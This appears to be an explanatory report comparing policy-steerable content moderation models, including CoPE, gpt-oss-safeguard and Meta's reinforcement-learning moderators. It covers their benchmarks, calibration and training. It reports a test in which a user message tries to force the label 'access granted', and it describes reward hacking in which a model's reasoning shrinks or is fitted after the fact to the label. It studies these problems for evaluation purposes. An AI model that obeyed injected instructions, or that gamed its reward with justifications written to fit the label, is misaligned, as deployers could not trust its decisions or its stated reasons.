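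This is a fairly strong reply for large platforms. Their front-line moderators mostly aren't allowed to use discretion, so their rules are already written to leave little room for judgement. These platforms lose nothing by giving a model similar rules, and they can use the team's procedure to find unclear rules easily.

It is weaker for rules that are vague for a reason. A ban on harassment has to cover remarks that are hurtful only because of what happened between two people the week before, which no list of phrases can capture. The developers don't know whether CoPE's low harassment score reflects inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject. If the subject is the problem, a deployer would have to change what the rule prohibits to make it precise enough for the model.

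CoPE also gives no warning when a policy is vague. It still returns a 1 or a 0, and the deployer may mistake a guess for an application of the rule. Rewording the policy and comparing the decisions would reveal some of these cases, and comparing models might reveal others. ROOST, a non-profit that distributes open-source safety tools, invited people to an October workshop, *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), to bring the rules for one topic and a few examples, and to see where several open models disagreed with the participants or with each other.

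The developers trained and tested CoPE only in English, though Gemma 2 supports other languages, and they had not systematically audited how it treats different groups. They suggest that contradictory labels might reduce some biases by keeping the model from learning one fixed cultural view, but present this as an open question.

### The decision models of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several companies released what they call decision models. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) explains that these models return scores for predefined answers instead of writing a response token by token. TypeSafe AI's Jev was the first to attract wide attention, and OpenAI and Amazon soon released their own, according to Cadena 3's *Musubi lanza un modelo de decisión AI para moderación de contenido*.

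PolicyLM-1.7B, which the company Musubi released on 6 October, has 1.7 billion parameters and, like CoPE, takes the deployer's policy as text. It scores a message under several categories in one pass. Musubi says this takes less than 50 milliseconds, fast enough for live chat, where platforms have mostly relied on fixed classifiers. CoPE was already close to this design because it outputs a single token, so the main gains over CoPE are speed and the ability to apply several policies at once.

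Zentropi followed on 22 October with CoPE-B-S1. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) explains that when a model answers several policy questions in one prompt, its answer to one can influence the others. A harassment rule might then change the decision under the drugs rule, and a deployer would have trouble noticing. Zentropi trained the new model to keep its answers independent, but still recommends rerunning low-confidence decisions one policy at a time before taking serious action.

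The company has also developed a steerability benchmark. The table lists the scores from Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) and the CoPE-B-S1 announcement alongside the average F1 scores from the May model card.

| Model | Steerability | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | 0.78 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | not in the card |
| gpt-oss-120b (an open OpenAI model) | 0.724 | 0.75 |
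| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.634 | 0.81 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | not in the card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | 0.52 |

The November announcement doesn't define the scores it gives, so it is hard to know what a difference of 0.1 means for a deployer. The ranking is still informative. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 0.52 and almost no steerability. Claude Opus 4.6 matched gpt-oss-120b on F1 but was far less steerable, which a deployer comparing only F1 scores would miss.

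CoPE-B-A4B had the highest F1 of the models in the table that the card covers. Zentropi had trained it on contradictory policies, but on the company's own benchmark it was still less steerable than two good general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b. CoPE-B-S1 scored higher, which may be because Zentropi trained it on more areas of safety. Its regular price is $0.01 per million tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-5.4, so a platform could afford to run it on every post.

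### An independent test of decision models

In October, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two decision models, Jev 1.13 and an open-source alternative called Laya, for *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Their results are relevant to the general claim that such models can follow a written policy, but not to CoPE-B-S1 or PolicyLM, which they did not test.

The most relevant test uses PluRule, a collection of paired Reddit comments. In each pair, one comment broke a rule of its community and the other complied. Given the community's rules, the model has to name the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. A model that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%.

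With the written rules alone, Jev scored 48.4% and Laya 35.8%. Jev named the right rule for 35.3% of violations and cleared 61.4% of compliant comments, while Laya named the right rule for only 3.9% of violations. A model that never flagged anything would have scored higher than both, though it would be useless as a moderator.

PluRule is hard even for GPT-5.2, a large reasoning model, which scored 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% with the surrounding discussion. Many Reddit rules depend on facts outside the comment, such as the day of the week or the author's reputation score. When Jev received the rules in a fuller form, it scored 62% on civility rules but only 32% on reputation rules. CoPE's developers left out rules that require outside information, so their claims apply to the easier rules.

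A second test used sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy. With the policy text alone, Jev flagged 98% of the violations but chose the exact outcome for only 29.4% of all sentences. Its accuracy implies that it also flagged about two-thirds of the permitted sentences. Jev seems to have responded more to hateful language in general than to the details of the policy.

Mazzoni and Failla gave the model the five most similar earlier cases with their outcomes, which raised Jev's score from 48.4% to 53.6% on PluRule and from 29.4% to 51.6% on the Facebook policy. Laya gained much less on PluRule and remained below 50%. Even with the earlier cases, Jev's confidence was only a rough guide to which PluRule decisions a deployer could automate. Its confidence was at least 0.8 for 41% of the decisions, and about two-thirds of those were correct.

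Mazzoni and Failla then removed the policy text and replaced the names of its parts with arbitrary codes, so that Jev could use only the five earlier cases. It scored 52.5%, slightly more than with the text and the cases together. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jev now chose only among the outcomes of those five cases instead of all 41 parts. It also recognised fewer of the specific violations (41% compared with 54%). But a model that does this well without the rules is getting much of its information from the labels.

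Mazzoni and Failla measured how well the models follow rules, but not how steerable they are, because they did not edit a rule and check whether the decisions changed. Their best results for Jev also depend on stored past decisions, which brings back some of the work that a written policy was supposed to save. If the forum extended its rule to requests for medicines, someone would have to find the stored cases where such requests had stayed up and relabel or delete them.

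## gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads the policy before each decision

Unlike Jev and CoPE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning about the policy and the post before it gives a label. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in two sizes, with weights that anyone may download, modify and use commercially. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it is a public version of Safety Reasoner, a tool the company built to check the outputs of its own products.

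### Inputs, outputs and training

The deployer puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the post in the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, explains that the model returns its reasoning separately from its final output. The policy sets the form of that output, which can be a 0 or 1, a rule number, or a short record with the decision, the rules applied, a confidence level and a rationale. The confidence level is a word such as "high", so a deployer would have to check how often "high" decisions are right before relying on it.

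The larger model has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token, and it fits on one H100, a data-centre processor. According to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model works correctly only with OpenAI's own message format, harmony. A deployer who puts a good policy in their own template instead could therefore get bad decisions.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgements of content under a policy matched those of human experts. OpenAI made the gpt-oss-safeguard models by fine-tuning gpt-oss, its general-purpose open models, and describes them as an implementation of the same approach. The launch documents don't list the policies used in that training, so outsiders can't tell how different a deployer's policy is from those.

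### Writing a policy for the model

The guide recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples near the boundary. The policy should avoid words like "generally" and "usually", because they leave the model to decide when the exceptions apply. It should also state which rule takes priority when two conflict, and that unclear cases go to a person.

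OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of ready-made policies. One of them, reprinted in the guide, includes a useful pair of examples about Benadryl, an allergy medicine that some teenagers have taken in dangerous amounts as a dare. The policy allows "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but treats the same question with "to try the challenge" added as a violation. The two differ only in the writer's purpose, which the model has to notice to apply the policy correctly.

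The guide gives 400 to 600 tokens as the best length for a policy, based on early testing, though the model can give reasonable output with about 10,000. A deployer can include several policies in one prompt, but each added policy slightly reduces accuracy.

Here is a shortened, invented policy for the neighbourhood forum.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Return 1 if the post breaks rule M1, 0 if it does not, and "review" if the policy does not settle the case. Add a one-sentence reason. |
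| Definitions | An offer for sale is a proposal to supply a medicine in exchange for payment. |
| Criteria | M1 prohibits offering prescription medicines for sale. Asking where to get them is allowed. |
| Examples | "Two inhalers, £10 each, message me": 1. "Which chemist still sells inhalers?": 0. |

A member posts: "Moving abroad on Friday with two sealed inhalers left over. Free to collect, but a few pounds towards petrol would be welcome."

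The answer depends on what "exchange" means in the definition. The model could return 0 because the inhalers are free and the money is optional, or 1 because the writer is asking for money while supplying a medicine. It could also return "review". All three answers are defensible under this draft. If the model returns 0 and the deployer disagrees, the model's reasoning may show which phrase needs work.

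Suppose the deployer adds the sentence "Payment includes any money the writer invites, even if it is optional." The expected label is now 1. But the new sentence could also affect a post from a neighbour who offers to collect other people's prescriptions and would like petrol money. The neighbour is supplying medicine and inviting payment, but isn't selling the medicine. The deployer should add such a post to the test set, decide on its label, and run the whole set again before using the new draft.

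The rule may also conflict with another one. If the forum lets members give away unwanted household items, the policy has to state whether that permission covers medicines.

### Accuracy under several policies at once

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models with their untuned originals, with Safety Reasoner, and with gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. In the internal test, the prompt contained several policies, and a model scored only if it labelled the content correctly under all of them. The other two columns give F1 on two public datasets, one that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which consists of user messages to a chatbot.

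| Model | Several policies, all correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (untuned) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (untuned) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The model's accuracy on each policy is higher than 46.3%, because that score counts only the cases where it gets every policy right. If a model has accuracy a on each of k policies and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability aᵏ. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but with ten, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each, and the untuned model's 32.5% to about 89%.

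Fine-tuning added 14 percentage points to the larger model's score on this test but only two or three points of F1 on the public sets. The public sets are probably less demanding, since each model had to follow only one policy at a time and a general idea of harmful content helps a lot. But the internal test is OpenAI's own, and if its policies resemble those in the training data, the larger gain comes partly from the model's familiarity with similar policies.

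OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a platform that already has such labels may prefer to train a classifier on them. The model suits a deployer with few examples, or one facing a new kind of harm.

The other limit is the amount of computation required. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of total computation for safety reasoning. It reduces the amount needed by having small classifiers pick out the content worth examining. In some cases it also runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can intervene afterwards. On a forum, running the model in the background would leave some violating posts visible until it had finished.

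### The case against relying on the written policy

Palla and colleagues tested how a policy's wording and layout affect a model's accuracy. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, 2,115 labelled texts, mostly drawn from users' requests for playlists, and varied the policy's form while keeping its meaning nearly the same. The model was most accurate with a structured version that used bullet points and least accurate with a verbose version. Converting the policy to a computer-readable format such as JSON also changed the accuracy.

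Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, scored almost the same (78.90% and 78.97%) but produced different decisions on some of the same texts. The retrained toxicity classifiers had a similar problem, though their decisions varied with the random seed. An editor who changes only a policy's punctuation or phrasing may therefore change the decision on some posts without meaning to.

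Such changes are hard to trace. Palla and colleagues point out that a bad decision may come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or a combination of the two, and that policy writers, prompt engineers and the model's provider all contributed to the decision. They recommend logging every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

A model's earlier training can also override the policy. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked two small general models to moderate content without a policy, then supplied one that was stricter or looser. Between 10% and 80% of the relevant decisions changed. The lowest figure is misleading because it counts true health claims that the model rightly left up under the strict policy. But Llama-3.1-8B did fail to apply the strict policy to false health claims, removing only 17% of those it had allowed without a policy.

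The paper *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* adds that providers train models to rank instructions, with the provider's own first, then those of the business using the model, then those of the end user. A deployer who types rules into a commercial model is therefore ranking them below instructions that it didn't write and may not be able to see. If the two conflict, the model is supposed to follow the provider's instructions. The paper concludes that testing prompts is necessary, but that even tested prompts can't guarantee how a system will behave.

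The paper also objects that, even if the technology worked perfectly, a model couldn't take responsibility for a decision, and a community that stopped applying its own rules would lose the expertise it needs to revise them. The paper would therefore let models assist moderators but not replace them.

Fine-tuned classifiers can't offer a guarantee either, as their disagreements after retraining show, so demanding one isn't a good reason to prefer another kind of model. The demand is a better argument for appeals and disclosure, which a deployer needs whichever model it uses.

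### Whether fine-tuning answers the critics

This evidence may apply less to gpt-oss-safeguard, because most of it concerns general models given a prompt, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned this model to apply policies. Deployers can also run it on their own computers, without a provider's hidden prompt taking priority over the policy.

The second point is sound, but part of the hierarchy remains. OpenAI's training is still in the weights, and the post still ranks below the policy. Anyone can write a post that tells the model to return 0. OpenAI trained the models to follow the system message over the user's, but they tend to do this less well than the original gpt-oss models. In one test, a user message tried to make the model write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time, compared with 78% for untuned gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller one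 resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its untuned version. OpenAI considers this less important because end users aren't meant to talk to these models. On a forum, though, members write every user message the model receives. The test took place in a chat setting, so it doesn't show how often a post could change its own label.

The best evidence for the fine-tuning is the comparison in OpenAI's table between each model and its untuned version. The tuned model did better in every column. OpenAI ran no comparable test of rewording or reformatting, so the reply doesn't yet answer Palla and colleagues' objection.

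An outside test gave mixed results. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, has 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. A model had to list exactly the rules that a conversation broke, usually five or more. The test had three levels. The rules were independent at the first level, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed everything in invented terms that no model could know from training. The researchers ran the test with the whole policy in the prompt, and again with one rule at a time plus any other text relevant to that rule.

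| Exact matches | Safeguard-120b, whole policy | Safeguard-120b, rule by rule | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, rule by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| Invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

Given a whole policy full of exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never found the right set of rules. Given one rule at a time, it came fairly close to GPT-5.5, a far more expensive model, except on the invented terms. So it seems able to apply a rule but not to work out how thirty of them interact. A deployer can work out those interactions in advance and give the model one rule at a time, which takes about 29 model runs per post for a typical policy at the second level.

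The test is harsh because the policies and conversations together averaged between 1,600 and 4,300 tokens, and one wrong rule makes the whole answer wrong. Language models also wrote the material and decided the labels, and experts confirmed a little over 90% of the labels they checked. A moderation model that only has to return 0 or 1 would do much better. The benchmark doesn't include untuned gpt-oss, so it can't show how much the fine-tuning helped.

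The forum's engineer would recognise some of the errors. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword without checking who was speaking, and treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it.

Fine-tuning a model for custom policies also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct label became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to accept custom policies, gave the new correct label in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Shuffling the rules, which should not change the answers, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

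Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had eroded DynaGuard's ability to follow policies, but this remains a guess because they compared it with a different model rather than its own untuned version. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen, and gpt-oss-safeguard also does this, but they didn't test it. Reasoning may not help everywhere. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, found that reasoning models were often much slower without being correspondingly better at changing their decisions when the policy changed.

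Fine-tuning on a single policy has clearer benefits. Barreto and colleagues trained Llama on examples labelled under a strict hate speech policy. The prompted model had wrongly removed 37% of harmless posts, and the fine-tuned one removed 5%, though it became slightly worse at catching offensive posts. The fine-tuned model also reversed fewer of its earlier "allow" decisions (21% instead of 48%). Barreto and colleagues count this as greater resistance to the policy, but most of the decisions it now kept were about harmless posts, which it had been trained to allow. The result supports OpenAI's remark about dedicated classifiers more than the defender's claim, because it concerns a fixed policy and the defender's claim is about new ones.

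Fine-tuning probably made gpt-oss-safeguard better at applying short policies, but there is no evidence that it is less sensitive to wording than a general model. Newer general models handle long policies better, so a deployer who can afford one has less reason to choose a specialised model.

### What the reasoning is worth in an audit

An auditor who finds that the petrol-money post stayed up can read the model's reasoning. If the reasoning includes the correct definition but treats optional money as something other than payment, the wording probably needs a change. If it relies on a rule that isn't in the policy, rewording M1 may not help. This allows some of the tracing that Palla and colleagues found so difficult. With rule numbers in the output, the auditor can also find every decision made under M1 and look for a pattern, which wouldn't be possible if the output were only zeros and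 ones.

The second kind of failure does occur. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. The company put no direct training pressure on these models' reasoning because it wants developers to see how they arrive at a label. Training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning might only make bad reasoning harder to spot. The raw reasoning is therefore meant for staff, and Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, a release post from a company that distributes the model, advises against showing it to general users. The short rationale in the final output is a separate text, and an auditor shouldn't assume that it matches the reasoning.

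Reasoning that cites the right rule doesn't prove that the rule caused the decision. OpenAI describes rewarding Safety Reasoner for agreeing with experts' judgements, but a model can reach the same judgements for reasons it doesn't write down. Meta's work on reinforcement learning for moderation gives some evidence that trained reasoning can become after-the-fact justification.

The deletion test gives an auditor firmer evidence. The auditor takes a sample of flagged posts, removes the rule that the model's reasoning cites for each one, and runs each post again several times, since the output can vary between runs. If the flag stays and no other rule covers the post, the cited rule wasn't needed for the decision, however well the reasoning explained it. If the flag goes, the rule mattered, though steps in the reasoning could still be wrong. The test doesn't require access to the model's activations,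 and the forum's deployer could run it on a hundred posts in an afternoon.

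## Meta's reinforcement learning for moderation decisions

A moderation model can learn to reason about a policy by copying written examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or by producing its own reasoning and getting a score for the result. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used supervised fine-tuning at the Chinese company Tencent to train two general-purpose models to sort Chinese texts into five kinds of harmful content and a harmless category. The models had 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the researchers had human labels for 7,200 training texts.

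After training on the labels alone, the larger model put every text in a test set from other sources into the same category. This is overfitting, in which a model learns patterns that hold in its training examples but not elsewhere. One text praised Malaysian Indians in Singapore for speaking many languages, and a model trained this way labelled it as discrimination or insult, presumably because ethnic groups often appeared in insulting training texts. The neighbourhood forum's model made a similar mistake with the word "sells".

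Ma and colleagues therefore added a written reason before each label. The model then had to predict a whole passage of analysis, and a crude link between a group's name and an insult does little to lower the loss on that passage. GPT-4 wrote the reasons without being given the correct label, because a model given the answer may make up an argument for it. If its label differed from the human one, the researchers prompted it once more and discarded the example if the labels still differed.

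The larger model's average F1 was 49.5% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on all of GPT-4's reasons raised it to 71.8%, and using only the filtered reasons raised it to 76.9%. GPT-4 itself scored 72.3%. The retry partly undid the precaution of hiding the label, because it revealed that GPT-4's first answer was wrong. With six categories, five possible labels remained, but on a yes-or-no decision the retry would have revealed the correct answer.

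The fine-tuned models did almost as well when they output only the label, so a deployer could limit the reasoning to training. But somebody still has to supply good reasons for the model to imitate.

### Learning by comparing answers

Reinforcement learning can start from labels alone. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three moderation tasks from Meta's production data. For each case, the model receives instructions, the policy and the content, sometimes with images and account details. It writes out its reasoning and then a decision.

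Their method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. (The "policy" in the name is the model in training, not a set of moderation rules.) The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training program compares the answers with each other. Each answer i gets a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage Aᵢ is the reward minus the group's average μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

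Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose the forum's deployer gives a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one. The model answers the inhaler question four times, and the correct label is "allowed".

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "The writer is asking for a medicine, not offering one. Allowed." | 1 | +0.58 |
| "Allowed." | 1 | +0.58 |
| "The post does not mention a medicine. Allowed." | 1 | +0.58 |
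| "The post mentions selling a medicine. Violates." | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training makes the first three answers more likely and the fourth less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change.

If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post. An error that the model makes every time therefore produces no training signal with this reward. If the forum's model always flags the inhaler question, the deployer first has to get it to answer correctly some of the time by another method, perhaps a few written demonstrations or a clearer rule.

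### What a reward for correct labels taught the model

The first three answers in the table have the same advantage, although only one contains sound reasoning. Meta ran into this problem when the reward depended on the label. The model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often ended up as an empty phrase followed by a decision. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was supposed to encourage. Performance also stopped improving early.

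They point out that moderation has no tool for checking each step of an argument about a policy, whereas compilers automatically reject code with certain errors.

As the model's answers got shorter during training, its rate of factual errors fell because it made fewer statements that could be wrong. Liu and colleagues measured the errors with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a separate tool for detecting made-up claims. They conclude that the model's understanding of the content and the policy had not improved, and that it increasingly wrote reasons to fit the expected label.

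The symptoms depended on whether the model had gone through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A model trained only by reinforcement learning drifted off topic and ignored instructions. Starting with supervised fine-tuning kept the format orderly, but the model made more false statements while arguing plausibly for its label. An auditor would probably find these false statements harder to notice than rambling.

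These checks measure whether the reasoning is accurate, but not whether it caused the decision, so they don't establish that the model wrote its reasons to fit the label. That interpretation is plausible, though, because the reward did not depend on the reasoning. Deleting the rule the model cited and running the case again would be a more direct test.

### A reward with four parts

To make the reasoning count, Liu and colleagues combined four scores with equal weights:

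R = ¼ × (accuracy + format + length + rubric)

The accuracy score checks whether the label is correct. The format score checks that the reasoning and decision appear in the required structure, and the length score checks that the reasoning's length is within a target range. For the rubric score, another language model or human annotators assess the reasoning against criteria for the task, such as whether the model compared two profile pictures correctly.

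In the inhaler example, suppose each score is 0 or 1, all four answers have the right format, and the three that give reasons are long enough.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Length | Rubric | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reason, "allowed" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.51 |
| No reason, "allowed" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| False reason, "allowed" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
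| Careless reason, "violates" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.90 |

Training now discourages the answer that gives only a label as strongly as the answer with the wrong decision. It still slightly encourages the answer with a false reason, because that answer scores well on everything except the rubric.

Meta tested the reward on the first of its three tasks. The table gives F1, with a range of uncertainty in brackets.

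| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| With length added | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| With length and rubric added | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The ranges in the first and last rows overlap for both models, so part of the gain may be chance, though a similar gain on two models makes a real improvement more likely. On Qwen3 8B, the length score added nothing by itself, and it isn't obvious that longer reasoning is better. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a moderation model for text, images, video and audio that was rewarded for keeping its reasoning concise.

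In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar reward on video advertisements from the Chinese platform Kuaishou. Adding a judge model's score for the reasoning raised F1 from 0.894 to 0.969. However, the judge is given the correct label and awards full marks only when both the reasoning and the conclusion are right, so some of the gain may come from rewarding the correct label twice. The judge may also give high scores to any good argument for the known answer, a problem Ma and colleagues tried to avoid by hiding the label from GPT-4.

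OpenAI avoided this risk with gpt-oss-safeguard by putting no direct training pressure on its reasoning. F1 rose when Meta added the rubric, which suggests better decisions but doesn't establish that an auditor can rely on the model's reasoning.

### Scores that pile up near 0 and 1

Deployers usually control precision by moving the threshold, but this works less well when the model reasons before deciding. The score is the probability the model assigns to "violates" when it writes its decision. By then, the reasoning has usually stated a conclusion, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose 100 posts score 0.99 and 75 of them break the rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes none of the 25 wrong flags, and raising it above 0.99 removes the 75 correct flags too.

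*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, studied this effect in safety classifiers. In one example, the probability a model gave that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Reasoning generally improved accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold so that a fine-tuned classifier wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of the unsafe ones with reasoning and 40.0% without. At those rates, on a forum where 1% of posts are violations, about 12% of flagged posts would be violations with reasoning and 29% without.

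A reward for correct answers can make the overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with such a reward. Its average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident. The reward depends only on how often the model answers correctly, so expressing doubt adds nothing to it, and a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on one correct answer.

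Meta's first remedy is to sample several passages of reasoning about the same post and average the scores:

P(violates | post) ≈ (1/N) Σ P(violates | post, reasoningᵢ)

If seven out of ten passages lead to a score of 0.99 and three to a score of 0.01, the average is about 0.70. This average reflects uncertainty that the score from any single passage would not show.

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging several answers as recall at 90% precision, the share of violations that a model catches when the threshold is set so that 90% of its flags are correct. On the second task, recall was 0.03 to 0.05 higher than with a single answer generated with the randomness turned off. A single answer with the randomness turned on had already gained 0.03, so averaging added at most about 0.02 and took several times the computation.

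The second remedy, reflection, gave a much larger gain. After its reasoning, the model writes a first decision, answers narrower questions about the evidence (such as whether the post contains a web link), and then writes a final decision. On the third task, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59, so a deployer who needs that precision would catch 59 of every 100 violations instead of 5.

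That comparison probably overstates the overall improvement in the scores. When scores bunch together at the top, a few confident errors can make 90% precision almost impossible to achieve. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, rose from 0.77 to 0.89. Liu and colleagues report this comparison for only one task.

Neither remedy trains the model to report its own uncertainty. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that calibration has to be trained for, because a reward for correctness does not produce it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one reward that does this:

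R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average reward is highest when its stated confidence is 0.7.

In the mathematics experiments, this reward reduced overconfidence but also lowered accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* largely avoids the loss of accuracy by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, but Meta used neither method.

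A deployer can't rely on an ordinary model's stated confidence. In Apple's tests, when at most 1% of safe texts could be flagged, thresholds based on stated confidence caught no unsafe texts on several datasets. Chegini and colleagues had more success averaging the scores a model gave with and without reasoning, but they tested this on detecting made-up answers, not on moderation.

### Agreement between repeated answers

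Reinforcement learning also made Meta's model more consistent across runs. On the second task, Liu and colleagues measured the share of cases in which at least half of the model's answers were correct. This share rose from 0.72 to 0.82 when the model answered each case once, and from 0.77 to 0.83 when it answered each case 32 times.

The rise from 0.72 to 0.82 was measured on single answers, without a majority vote, so it is a gain in ordinary accuracy. Better evidence of consistency is that taking the majority of 32 answers improved accuracy by 5 percentage points before reinforcement learning but only 1 point afterwards. The repeated answers must have agreed more often after training, so the deployer gains little by running the model more than once.

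The majority answer was still wrong in about 17% of cases, so agreement between runs doesn't guarantee accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to choose correct answers it could already produce, and adds little new ability. The test covers only repeated runs of one model, so it doesn't show whether versions retrained with different random seeds would agree.

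### A few hundred labels instead of tens of thousands

Expert labels are slow to produce. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

Liu and colleagues report that models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. They used 661 examples for the first task and 200 for the third. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had already had supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples, typically raising recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points. The gain was smaller when the earlier fine-tuning had used tens of thousands of examples.

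If the claim holds up, it matters a lot for control, because a deployer that changed a rule could relabel a few hundred posts and retrain in weeks. But Meta used high-quality examples for reinforcement learning and sampled them in the same way as the data that defined the correct decisions, so part of the advantage may come from better labels. Training both kinds of model on the same few hundred examples would separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method.

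A later Meta paper, *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), found no such advantage with noisier labels. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to detect misleading advertisements from about 120,000 examples, most of them labelled by a larger model. Supervised fine-tuning reached an F1 of 75.3% on legitimate advertisements, compared with 72.4% for reinforcement learning. They expected label noise to hurt reinforcement learning in particular. A deployer has more reason to try reinforcement learning with a small set of careful labels than with a large set of doubtful ones.

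Their method scored 79.3%, better than both. It uses one model to describe the advertisement and the web page it leads to, and another to apply the policy by reading only those descriptions. The method scored 78.2% even when all the violating training examples were synthetic, which would help a deployer launch a rule before collecting any real violations.

The describing model is rewarded when the judging model reaches the correct label, so it could learn to slant its descriptions towards that label, much as Meta's earlier model fitted its reasons to the label. Ahmed and colleagues considered an extra reward for faithful descriptions but gave it no weight. They report that a penalty for straying too far from the original model was enough to keep the descriptions faithful.

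### Training on the cases that divide the model

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the number of examples further. They had an untrained Qwen3 8B answer each example from the first task six times, and sorted the examples by whether the answers were all correct, all wrong or mixed. They then ran reinforcement learning on different subsets.

| Training examples | Stated number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
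| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Mixed and all-correct | 601 | 0.86 |
| All-correct only | 566 | 0.79 |
| Mixed only | 61 | 0.88 |

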